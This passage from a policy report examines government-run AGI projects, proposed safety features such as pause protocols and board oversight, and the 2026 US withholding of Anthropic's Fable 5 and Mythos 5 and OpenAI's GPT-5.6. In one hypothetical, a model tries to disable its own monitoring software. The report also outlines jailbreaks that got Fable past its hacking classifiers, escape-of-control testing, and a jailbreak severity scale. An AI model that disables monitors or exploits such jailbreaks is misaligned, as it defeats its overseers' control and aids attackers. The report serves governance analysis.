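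The word "adopts" signals a weaker commitment here than it would in a company's own safety framework. Z.ai's staff helped write recommendations for developers in general, but the company did not promise to suspend its own release if a model crossed a red line. A Tsinghua University listing describes the 2025 test report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but names no institution or company. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly committed to following the laboratory's limits.

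Still, the laboratory's lines have reached a leading developer, something the Energy Department has not attempted with the models it uses. A rival that wanted to publish a framework could now adopt a version that Z.ai's staff helped adapt to the way most Chinese companies release their models. The Chinese government could also make the lines compulsory without waiting for the companies, but so far its cybersecurity standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to draw up their own shared rules for downloadable models.

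## What a government-run project to build powerful AI would look like

State laboratories today mostly use, test or advise on models that companies built. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed that the American government pursue the most powerful AI itself. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the commission means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

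Under the commission's proposal, Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which requires American suppliers to fill the government's orders first. Neither measure concerns safety, and the commission left open who would own the finished model, who could stop a training run and how much risk was acceptable. Other proposals answer those questions in very different ways.

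### Four designs

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines the most centralised version, in which the government brings all frontier development into one project under its direct control. The government might not have to buy any companies to do this. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the supply of essential materials. If the project took most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that experts dispute whether a president could go this far without Congress or the courts. An expert board would approve the largest training runs and set the acceptable level of risk.

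The congressional commission's contracts would be closer to a public-private partnership, in which companies build the models and the government pays for them and sets the goals. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that American policy will gradually move towards a similar arrangement, modelled on the defence industry. Companies would remain privately owned but hold security clearances, work on classified versions of their models and give the government priority in a crisis. A contract could set a risk tolerance and allow the government to withhold payment from a company that exceeded it, though the public might never see a classified contract.

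Nationalisation would make the government the owner of the companies. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over both companies if investors abandon them, and split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the data centres would become local or regional utilities, like public water or electricity suppliers. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, though none competes with the leading American companies.

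The fourth design spreads control across several countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Training would take place at heavily guarded sites, and countries would join partly to get access to advanced chips. Belfield expected the largest training runs of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, more than almost any company could afford. Belfield also proposes that national regulators assess training runs before they start, and that an international agency check the regulators' work.

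| Design | Who owns the models | Who decides on training and release | Where the risk tolerance would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | The federal government | An expert board on safety, with the president able to order a halt | Thresholds set by the board |
| Public-private partnership | Probably the companies | The companies, within the terms of their contracts | The contracts, which may be secret |
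| Nationalised companies | The public | A government agency under Congress | A statute or the agency's own rules |
| Allied project | Probably the partners jointly | The partners, with approval from national regulators | Shared standards that an international agency monitors |

Only Hastings-Woodhouse discusses risk tolerance in detail. For the other three designs, the last column is an inference about where a risk tolerance would most naturally go.

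### The nationalisation debate of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, noted that this was close to the position of Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist who had proposed that the public own half of the major AI companies. A day later, Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that David Sacks had attacked the senator's plan and warned against nationalisation. By July, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a 5 percent stake for the government (Masnick 2026, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*).

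Most of the argument over nationalizing AI was about money. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* describes the debate as shifting from whether to regulate AI to who owns it and the wealth it creates. A 5 percent stake would give the government a share of the profits but no power to stop a training run. A 50 percent stake might give it that power, but it would also put the government under the commercial pressure that public ownership is supposed to remove. If the government owned half of a company worth $1 trillion, and delaying a model for safety reasons cut the company's value by 2 percent, the delay would cost the government $10 billion.

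The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to control AI companies rather than take a share of their profits. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and calls for the government to seize the companies without compensation under the Defense Production Act. Ackerman quotes a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and asks why people who believe this should keep building it. This is a good argument for taking the decision away from the companies, but it does not show that the government would be more cautious, since officials may accept the same risk for other reasons.

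In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both government ownership and central management of AI. He thinks every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for political control in the name of safety, security or jobs. But even if such demands are common, a particular one may still be justified. Governments took control of nuclear weapons, for example, and few people now want private companies to own them.

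A formal takeover looks unlikely without a crisis. It would raise difficult questions about compensation, patents, liability and the constitution. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins more quietly, with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and export controls. The Cairo Review calls this soft nationalisation and thinks it is already under way. It lists four events that could push the government further:

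- a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold
- officials learn of a major training run too late to assess it
- the armed forces come to depend on private models
- China makes a breakthrough

### Less commercial pressure, but more rivalry between states

Supporters of a single project expect it to be more careful because it would have no domestic competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could apply one set of thresholds for pausing without giving the least careful American company an advantage. That would address the objection to pausing alone that Anthropic raised when it rewrote its policy.

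However, the project would still have foreign competitors, and in the race model, hostile states with a narrow lead cut more corners than friendly companies with the same lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether a single project would at least widen the American lead. Pooling every company's chips should speed up American development and leave more time to pause later. But China might pool its chips too, and bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project.

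Suppose American companies are 24 months from AGI and their Chinese rivals are 30 months away, so the lead is six months. Pooling chips cuts the American time to 18 months and doubles the lead to 12. If China then does the same and cuts its time to 24 months, the lead is back to six months. Both countries will also reach AGI six months earlier, which leaves less time for safety research.

China might not copy an American takeover exactly. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing already steers its companies through data rules, model registration, state contracts and access to computing power. Formal ownership would add little control and could drive away the researchers who make the companies useful. But Beijing could direct more chips to its leading developers if it saw an American project as a threat.

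Experts also disagree about whether speed itself is dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that the race is already causing developers to cut corners. Sarah Kreps worries more about the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how close their rivals are and may miscalculate. If Kreps is right, a faster project could shorten the most dangerous period, but this would help little if the resulting model were unsafe.

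A fair comparison must also consider how companies could be better regulated. Forethought argues that the government could restrain several companies by law without merging them. A merger would also end any race to the top between them, and teams within the single project might still race each other.

### Whether one decision-maker would use the lead

A single project with a comfortable lead could spend months making a model safer. To do so, its leaders would have to know how long the lead was and be willing to use it.

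Governments have misjudged such leads before. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American commentators compared the release to the launch of Sputnik. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* accuses the congressional commission of calling for a race on "threadbare evidence".

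Willingness to pause is a harder problem. Forethought warns that a government that created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause at the crucial time, even with a larger lead than separate companies would have had. A project leader who stopped for five months would have to explain to Congress why a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI had paused. Deadlines would add to the pressure, because officials who missed a promised date would look like failures. A law that made each stage conditional on safety would protect a cautious leader better than one that listed safety as a goal alongside speed.

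### Security and secrecy

The case for a single project is stronger on security. Suppose four companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 34 percent.

A single project could therefore be three times as easy to steal from as any one of the four companies and still be slightly safer than all four combined. It would also have the intelligence agencies' help, which RAND's researchers thought a company would probably need to defend itself against the best state hackers.

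Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but expects foreign governments to try harder and sooner to do so. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks a single project is more likely to stop criminals and smaller states than to stop China, which has the resources for a determined attack. The government could also give several companies the same protection without merging them, though a thief would still need to find a weak point in only one of them.

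### Legitimacy and concentrated power

Schneier and Sanders think democratic oversight would make AI open, transparent and responsive to the public. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how much danger the public should face. But voters can judge that decision only if they know about it, and the security case for a single project depends on secrecy, because publishing its most dangerous model for everyone to inspect would also give it to thieves.

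A government project could publish its risk tolerance, test results and reasons while keeping the weights secret, much as the nuclear regulator published its safety goals without revealing how to build a weapon. None of the four designs guarantees that it would. Without that information, the public might know less about a government project than it now knows about OpenAI or Anthropic.

A merger would also remove outside critics. Employees of competing companies have the expertise and incentive to expose a rival's misconduct. Forethought is especially worried about secret loyalties, in which someone secretly trains a model to serve a particular person. Fewer independent experts could notice this if there were a single project close to the president. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war between great powers and lasting authoritarian rule as high under a national project and medium under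 light regulation of companies.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the extreme case, in which very rapid progress after AGI could let the first project to reach it decide whether anyone else kept any power. The project might share its models with other governments, but it wouldn't have to. *AI centralization and the One Ring* discusses the same danger and suggests that having more than one project could remove much of the concern.

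Designers could limit a single project's power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by barring it from political lobbying. Forethought doubts that such limits would last, because the project's leaders could abandon them without losing customers to a competitor. It tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

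### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features intended to make a centralised project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. The proposals draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and on precedents from nuclear regulation, aviation and intelligence. The paper does not report how many experts Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed or where they disagreed, so it is better read as a set of reasoned proposals than as an expert consensus.

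**Information escalation** is meant to get bad news to the top quickly. Technical teams would report every few months, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could appeal to a panel, and could stay anonymous by having someone else present their case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar process.

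**Pause protocols** would let even a junior technician stop a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The official who carried out the pause would avoid contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt. Training could restart only after the technical team presented a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed this rule would probably have to pause.

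**Board oversight** would have civilian technical experts set the acceptable level of risk and approve the largest training runs and important internal uses of a model. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, with no more than three from one party. It can only make recommendations to the Energy Department, while the AI board's decisions would be binding. Choosing members could be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

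**Audit and risk monitoring** would involve two bodies. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for gaps in the rules. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each major step. In 1983 the National Research Council, an American scientific body, advised government agencies to distinguish between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it, but it did not want separate staff for each task. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the staff because officials who want to continue the project may otherwise influence the estimate.

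**A geopolitics division** would track rival countries and prepare for crises such as stolen weights, a military threat, a Chinese breakthrough or an attempted coup within the project. It would be independent of the people building the model, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster. If the United States paused because of an imminent danger, the division would plan to tell China, share evidence and seek a treaty.

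**A verification project** would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying such a treaty. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched uranium, but a forbidden training run leaves no comparable physical trace. One option is to build controls into the chips. An early study estimated that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concentrated work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests housing this research in a national laboratory such as Sandia, outside the secret part of the project, so that foreign scientists could take part.

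**An automated research plan** would limit the use of AI to improve AI. The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have and how much the work could speed up. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that research moving 30 times faster might need 30 times as many hours of human review. If one person could review a normal day's work in an hour, the faster project would need 30 hours of review each day, or about four full-time reviewers.

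Hastings-Woodhouse does not say in what order to introduce the features, but some would be much harder to add later.

| Feature | What should exist before the project starts |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Legal protection for employees and contractors who report dangers |
| Pause protocols | Provisional thresholds, tests for them, and a named person who can stop a run |
| Board oversight | An act of Congress giving the board binding authority |
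| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors with a legal right to see the project's records |
| Geopolitics division | An independent estimate of how close rivals are |
| Verification project | Research already under way, because prototypes take so long |
| Automated research plan | Limits on the AI tools that the first staff bring with them |

The board is the most urgent, because Congress would have the most influence before it approves the money. Once the project had thousands of staff and a lead to protect, its supporters could argue that any new check would help China. Government researchers can begin work on the thresholds now, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. The estimate of rivals' progress also has to come early, because a mistaken estimate could be the reason for starting the project.

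### A failed test with a rival six months behind

Suppose Heron's makers are training a more powerful successor. In 3 percent of safety tests, it tries to switch off the software that monitors it. Engineers think they need five months to fix this, and analysts think a rival state is six months behind.

In a company, the safety team would report the result to executives, who would decide whether to continue. The executives would know a great deal about their own model but would have to judge the rival mostly from its published models and press reports. A competitor clause might require them to wait for part of the five months, or it might not apply.

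In a government project with all seven features, a technician could stop the run immediately. The auditors and risk team would have a report within an hour, and the board would have one a few hours later. The geopolitics division would estimate the rival's progress from classified intelligence, data-centre electricity use and chip smuggling. Restarting the run would require the votes of a large majority of the board. If the board had five members and a two-thirds vote were required, two members could keep the run stopped.

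| | Company | Government project with the seven features |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the run at once | Usually executives | Any technician, or the president |
| Who decides whether to restart | Executives, sometimes with their board | An expert board, by a large majority |
| Evidence about the model | The company's tests, sometimes with outside evaluators | Similar tests, a safety case and a separate risk estimate |
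| Evidence about the rival | Mostly public information | Classified intelligence |
| What the public learns | What the company publishes or the law requires | Possibly nothing |

Suppose continuing without the fix carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, and the fix would cut that to 2 percent. If the rival finishes first, the chance of disaster is 20 percent. Let *x* be the probability that the rival is really less than five months behind and would overtake during the pause. The chance of disaster with a pause is then

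(1 − *x*) × 2 percent + *x* × 20 percent.

If *x* is 25 percent, pausing carries a 6.5 percent risk and is clearly better than continuing. If *x* is 50 percent, the risk of pausing rises to 11 percent and continuing looks slightly safer. The better choice switches from pausing to continuing when *x* passes about 44 percent, even though the safety test result stays the same. The people who estimate the rival's progress therefore have nearly as much influence over the decision as the people who test the model.

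That estimate is open to dispute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese models perform close to the frontier, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Someone who wanted to continue could cite the first finding to show that the lead is short, while someone who wanted to pause could cite the second, because a rival that learns by copying will slow down if it has no new model to copy.

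A government would probably have better evidence about the rival than a company would, but it might also fear the rival more. If officials considered a foreign victory twice as bad as the 20 percent figure implies, pausing with *x* at one in four would count as an 11.5 percent risk, so they would continue. The congressional commission's plan includes no independent board, so an official whose job was to win the race might make that judgement alone.

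### What a project would inherit from companies

A government project would need people who have trained a frontier model, and nearly all of them work for companies. The congressional commission would hire the companies through contracts, and Schneier and Sanders would keep the companies' research teams together. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a centralised project might bring in many or even most of the companies' employees. If Heron's developers moved to the government payroll, they would probably run the same virology test and interpret an unclear result the same way as before.

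Hastings-Woodhouse wants stricter rules than the companies have, but starts from the companies' own practices. At the time of the paper, OpenAI tested its models each time effective training computation doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. Hastings-Woodhouse offers these intervals as precedents for the government's reporting rules. The proposed audit team resembles an Anthropic team that tries to break the company's own safety methods. At first the board would have little except company tests to judge models by, so company norms would shape the project before the board had set any risk tolerances.

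A government project would inherit fewer company habits if it lost many experienced people. Schneier and Sanders propose paying staff on civil service scales and accept that some would leave. Security clearances would exclude others, particularly foreign citizens. Such losses might also make it harder for the project to build a frontier model or recognise a dangerous one.

Governments also have their own safety traditions. The weapons laboratories have worked to numerical safety limits since 1968, while most AI companies still have none. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set such limits for AI and to draw its members from government testers and independent research groups. If Congress gave the board real power, the board could reject a company's tests as inadequate or demand a wider margin for error.

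A government may also discard company rules because it finds them too strict. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review describes this as a dispute over who decides what counts as safe use. Under public ownership, staff who supported those limits would have had no separate company to defend them. A government that took over a company might keep its tests but drop some of its limits on use.

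How much a government project inherited from companies would depend largely on how it began. Belfield's pilot would give officials time to write their own tests and compare them with the companies' methods before taking over larger models. A government that seized a company in an emergency would have to use whatever tests it found there. According to the Cairo Review, a formal takeover is most likely to happen in a crisis.

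## Government testing and control of model releases

A government can decide how much danger the public faces from a frontier model without owning the company that built it, by testing the model and stopping its release if the test goes badly. For Heron, officials would need access to the model before launch, tests of its virology capabilities and its filters, a risk limit to compare the results with (such as a one-in-500 yearly chance of an attack), and the legal power to hold the model back if the risk exceeded that limit.

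During 2026 the United States had, in some form, access to models, tests, a limit and the legal power to stop a release, but these were spread across different offices. CAISI, the American testing body, had the access and tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, was responsible for setting the limit. The power to stop a release came from an export law. Britain's AI Security Institute had only access and tests.

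### What the two institutes test

The British institute opened in November 2023 and is part of the government's science and technology department. Its staff test whether models can help people hack computers or make biological and chemical weapons, whether the models might escape human control, and how hard it is to get past their safeguards. Companies often give the institute access to their models before release, but no statute requires them to.

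In April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The testers built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and captured the network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had captured it. The network had no defenders, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-protected organisation. It also did not specify what level of hacking ability would be too high.

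According to the law firm Taft's briefing *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had voluntarily submitted models to CAISI by June 2026. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can use such a version to learn what Heron could do for someone who got past its filters, and the ordinary version to learn how hard the filters are to get past. CAISI also examines foreign models after their release. In May it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. A decision to pause may depend on such estimates.

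Neither institute can stop a release, but each can warn the developer and other officials, who may or may not act. Before Anthropic launched a model called Fable 5 in June, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. They looked mainly for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that nobody had found one, but that somebody probably would eventually.

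A clean result of this kind doesn't rule out many successful attacks after release. If testers find nothing in 3,000 hours, and such tricks turn up at a steady rate, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. But attackers who spend 100,000 hours after the release could still find up to 100. Testers can improve on this by being more skilled than the attackers or by watching for new tricks after the release, but neither helps much unless somebody is ready to act on what they find.

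### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in setting up the process.

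The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the first outside users. The order sets the 30 days before the developer first gives the model to "other trusted partners", although Fortune (2026) described them as coming before "broader release". Officials could therefore have a model well over a month before the public does.

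The order is limited in two ways. It covers only hacking, so Heron could score at a specialist's level in virology, or resist its developers' control, without becoming a covered model. It also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but regretted that the system was not compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed the ordinary rulemaking process. Within ten days of signing it, the administration had found a way to compel a developer and had used it with almost no process.

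### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that block hacking requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch.

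On Thursday evening Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

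The letter required a licence before any foreign national could have access to the models, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The jailbreak mattered because it might let them get past Fable's filters. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further worry that an organisation in China had already gained access to Mythos.

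Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". More than 80 security executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end.

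The administration's complaint was as much about Anthropic's attitude as about the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports David Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said that if Anthropic had moved to fix the model or pause access, the order "would have never happened". Both sides agree that Anthropic considered the finding minor.

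The disagreement is partly about what to compare Fable with. If anyone can get the same help from an older model, withdrawing Fable makes the world no safer. Officials could reply that Fable is much better at hacking than Haiku, so even a harmless breach of its filters is a warning. Anthropic says it deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique only got requests within that margin through. Independent testers could settle this technical question, but the government published neither its evidence nor its reasoning.

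On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested those models by the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the order, and whether it had followed the notice procedure that export law requires for new technologies. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act a few weeks later.

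The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department has often told companies by private letter that they need a licence, mainly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no precedent for a letter this broad. An expert told Reuters that the department had never before used this 2018 power over emerging technologies. Customers use Anthropic's models over the internet without receiving a copy, and export rules do not normally cover such remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending laws on transferring technology to merely using it. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, which left the legal question unsettled.

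### What changed before the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable was back on public sale on 1 July.

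Anthropic made a small technical change. It trained a new classifier that, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had led another part of the same department to remove the model.

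Anthropic's promises to the government changed much more. The German broadcaster DW lists three conditions from Lutnick's letter of 30 June: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for government tests. Congress had required none of this. The government obtained these terms, including those for future models, by removing two existing models.

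The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting one. The first proposal scores a jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it.

Combining the scores is the hard part. Suppose each runs from 0 to 3. Amazon's technique might get 0 for added capability, because older models can do the same, 1 for breadth, 3 for ease, because Anthropic called it relatively simple, and 2 for how easily others could find it. Adding these scores gives 6 out of 12, which sounds moderately serious, but multiplying them gives zero. Anthropic would presumably favour multiplying, so that a jailbreak that adds no new capability scores zero, while an official who wanted early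 warning might prefer adding. If the government adopts the companies' scale, the companies will have set much of the limit that the government applies to them.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model before its release. The concern was again that a model good at finding flaws in software would help foreign militaries and spies.

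On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected to have to stagger the launch. It did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the process more mildly, saying that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, Fortune reports. The company said that cooperating was the fastest way to a full release, but that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default because it kept good tools from the people who defend computer systems.

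OpenAI's own standard gave less reason to wait. The company judged that GPT-5.6 was below the Critical threshold in its framework and was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. The government was therefore more cautious than the company's written policy required, though outsiders could not see what standard the government was using.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. In early July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the company had a green light. OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after its limited launch. A White House official rejected the term "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

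### Whether this amounts to licensing

Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, had already argued that the United States now had an "ad hoc and opaque" compulsory licensing system for frontier AI. Kahn quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school, who called it a backdoor licensing regime. Kahn also quotes Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on the Trump administration's AI policy and thinks that officials make up the requirements as they react to events, and that the rules are in practice harsher for organisations the administration dislikes. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still describing a "de facto" licensing system in October.

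The White House can cite the text of its order, which rules this out. Knowing what a licence normally involves makes the two descriptions easier to compare.

| | The June order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer need permission? | No | Yes, for any foreign user | Officially no |
| What happens if it goes ahead without? | Nothing | Criminal and civil penalties | No stated penalty |
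| Can it read the criteria in advance? | The threshold is classified | No | No |
| Who chooses the first users? | The developer and the government together | Anthropic at first, then the Commerce Department | OpenAI, with government approval |

For Anthropic's models in June, the critics are clearly right, because the letter used the word "license" and threatened penalties. The letter does not contradict the order, whose disclaimer covers only its own section on model releases and does not limit agencies' powers under other laws. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear, because OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request. But the request came two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's best models in an afternoon, and a person familiar with that episode had told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". An administration official also said that any model at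 the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. A developer that heard all this would probably treat a request as an instruction.

Licensing in this loose sense may still be better than nothing. Anthropic and others who support a government power to block dangerous models have little ground to object that officials used one. Anthropic objected to how they used it. It wants the law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and its later draft bill tried to provide one that suited it.

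### A limit that outsiders cannot read

The White House says it finalised the voluntary framework on 1 August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September. Conner notes that the public does not know, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose institute has no legal right to American models and could lose its pre-release access to them.

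On 1 September Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices under the Freedom of Information Act. The group wants the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Allen argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

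There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the government worries about most. Some of the tests may also use flaws that nobody has repaired. For similar reasons, the nuclear weapons agency gave Anthropic signs of a dangerous conversation but not the secrets behind them. There is also a case for flexibility, because the danger depends on the defenders as well as the model. The official who wanted Mythos-level models to go through the government explained that the government's own systems had to be strong enough first. A model that is too dangerous in June may be acceptable in September, once banks and ministries have repaired the flaws it can find, but a limit written into a statute would not adjust to those repairs.

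These arguments justify hiding the test questions, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the procedure, the list of participants or the legal basis, none of which would help a hacker. The government could also publish the level of risk it accepts without revealing how it measures risk.

Keeping the limit secret makes it harder to meet, even for a developer that wants to obey it. Suppose officials hold Heron back and say only that it is too dangerous. If their secret limit is a one-in-500 yearly chance of an attack, Heron's filters already meet it, and the problem must be something else. If the limit is one in 800, the filters have to stop about 97% of would-be attackers instead of 90%. The engineers can't tell whether to improve the filters or look for another problem. A rival developer with a similar model learns from Heron's case only that it should contact federal officials.

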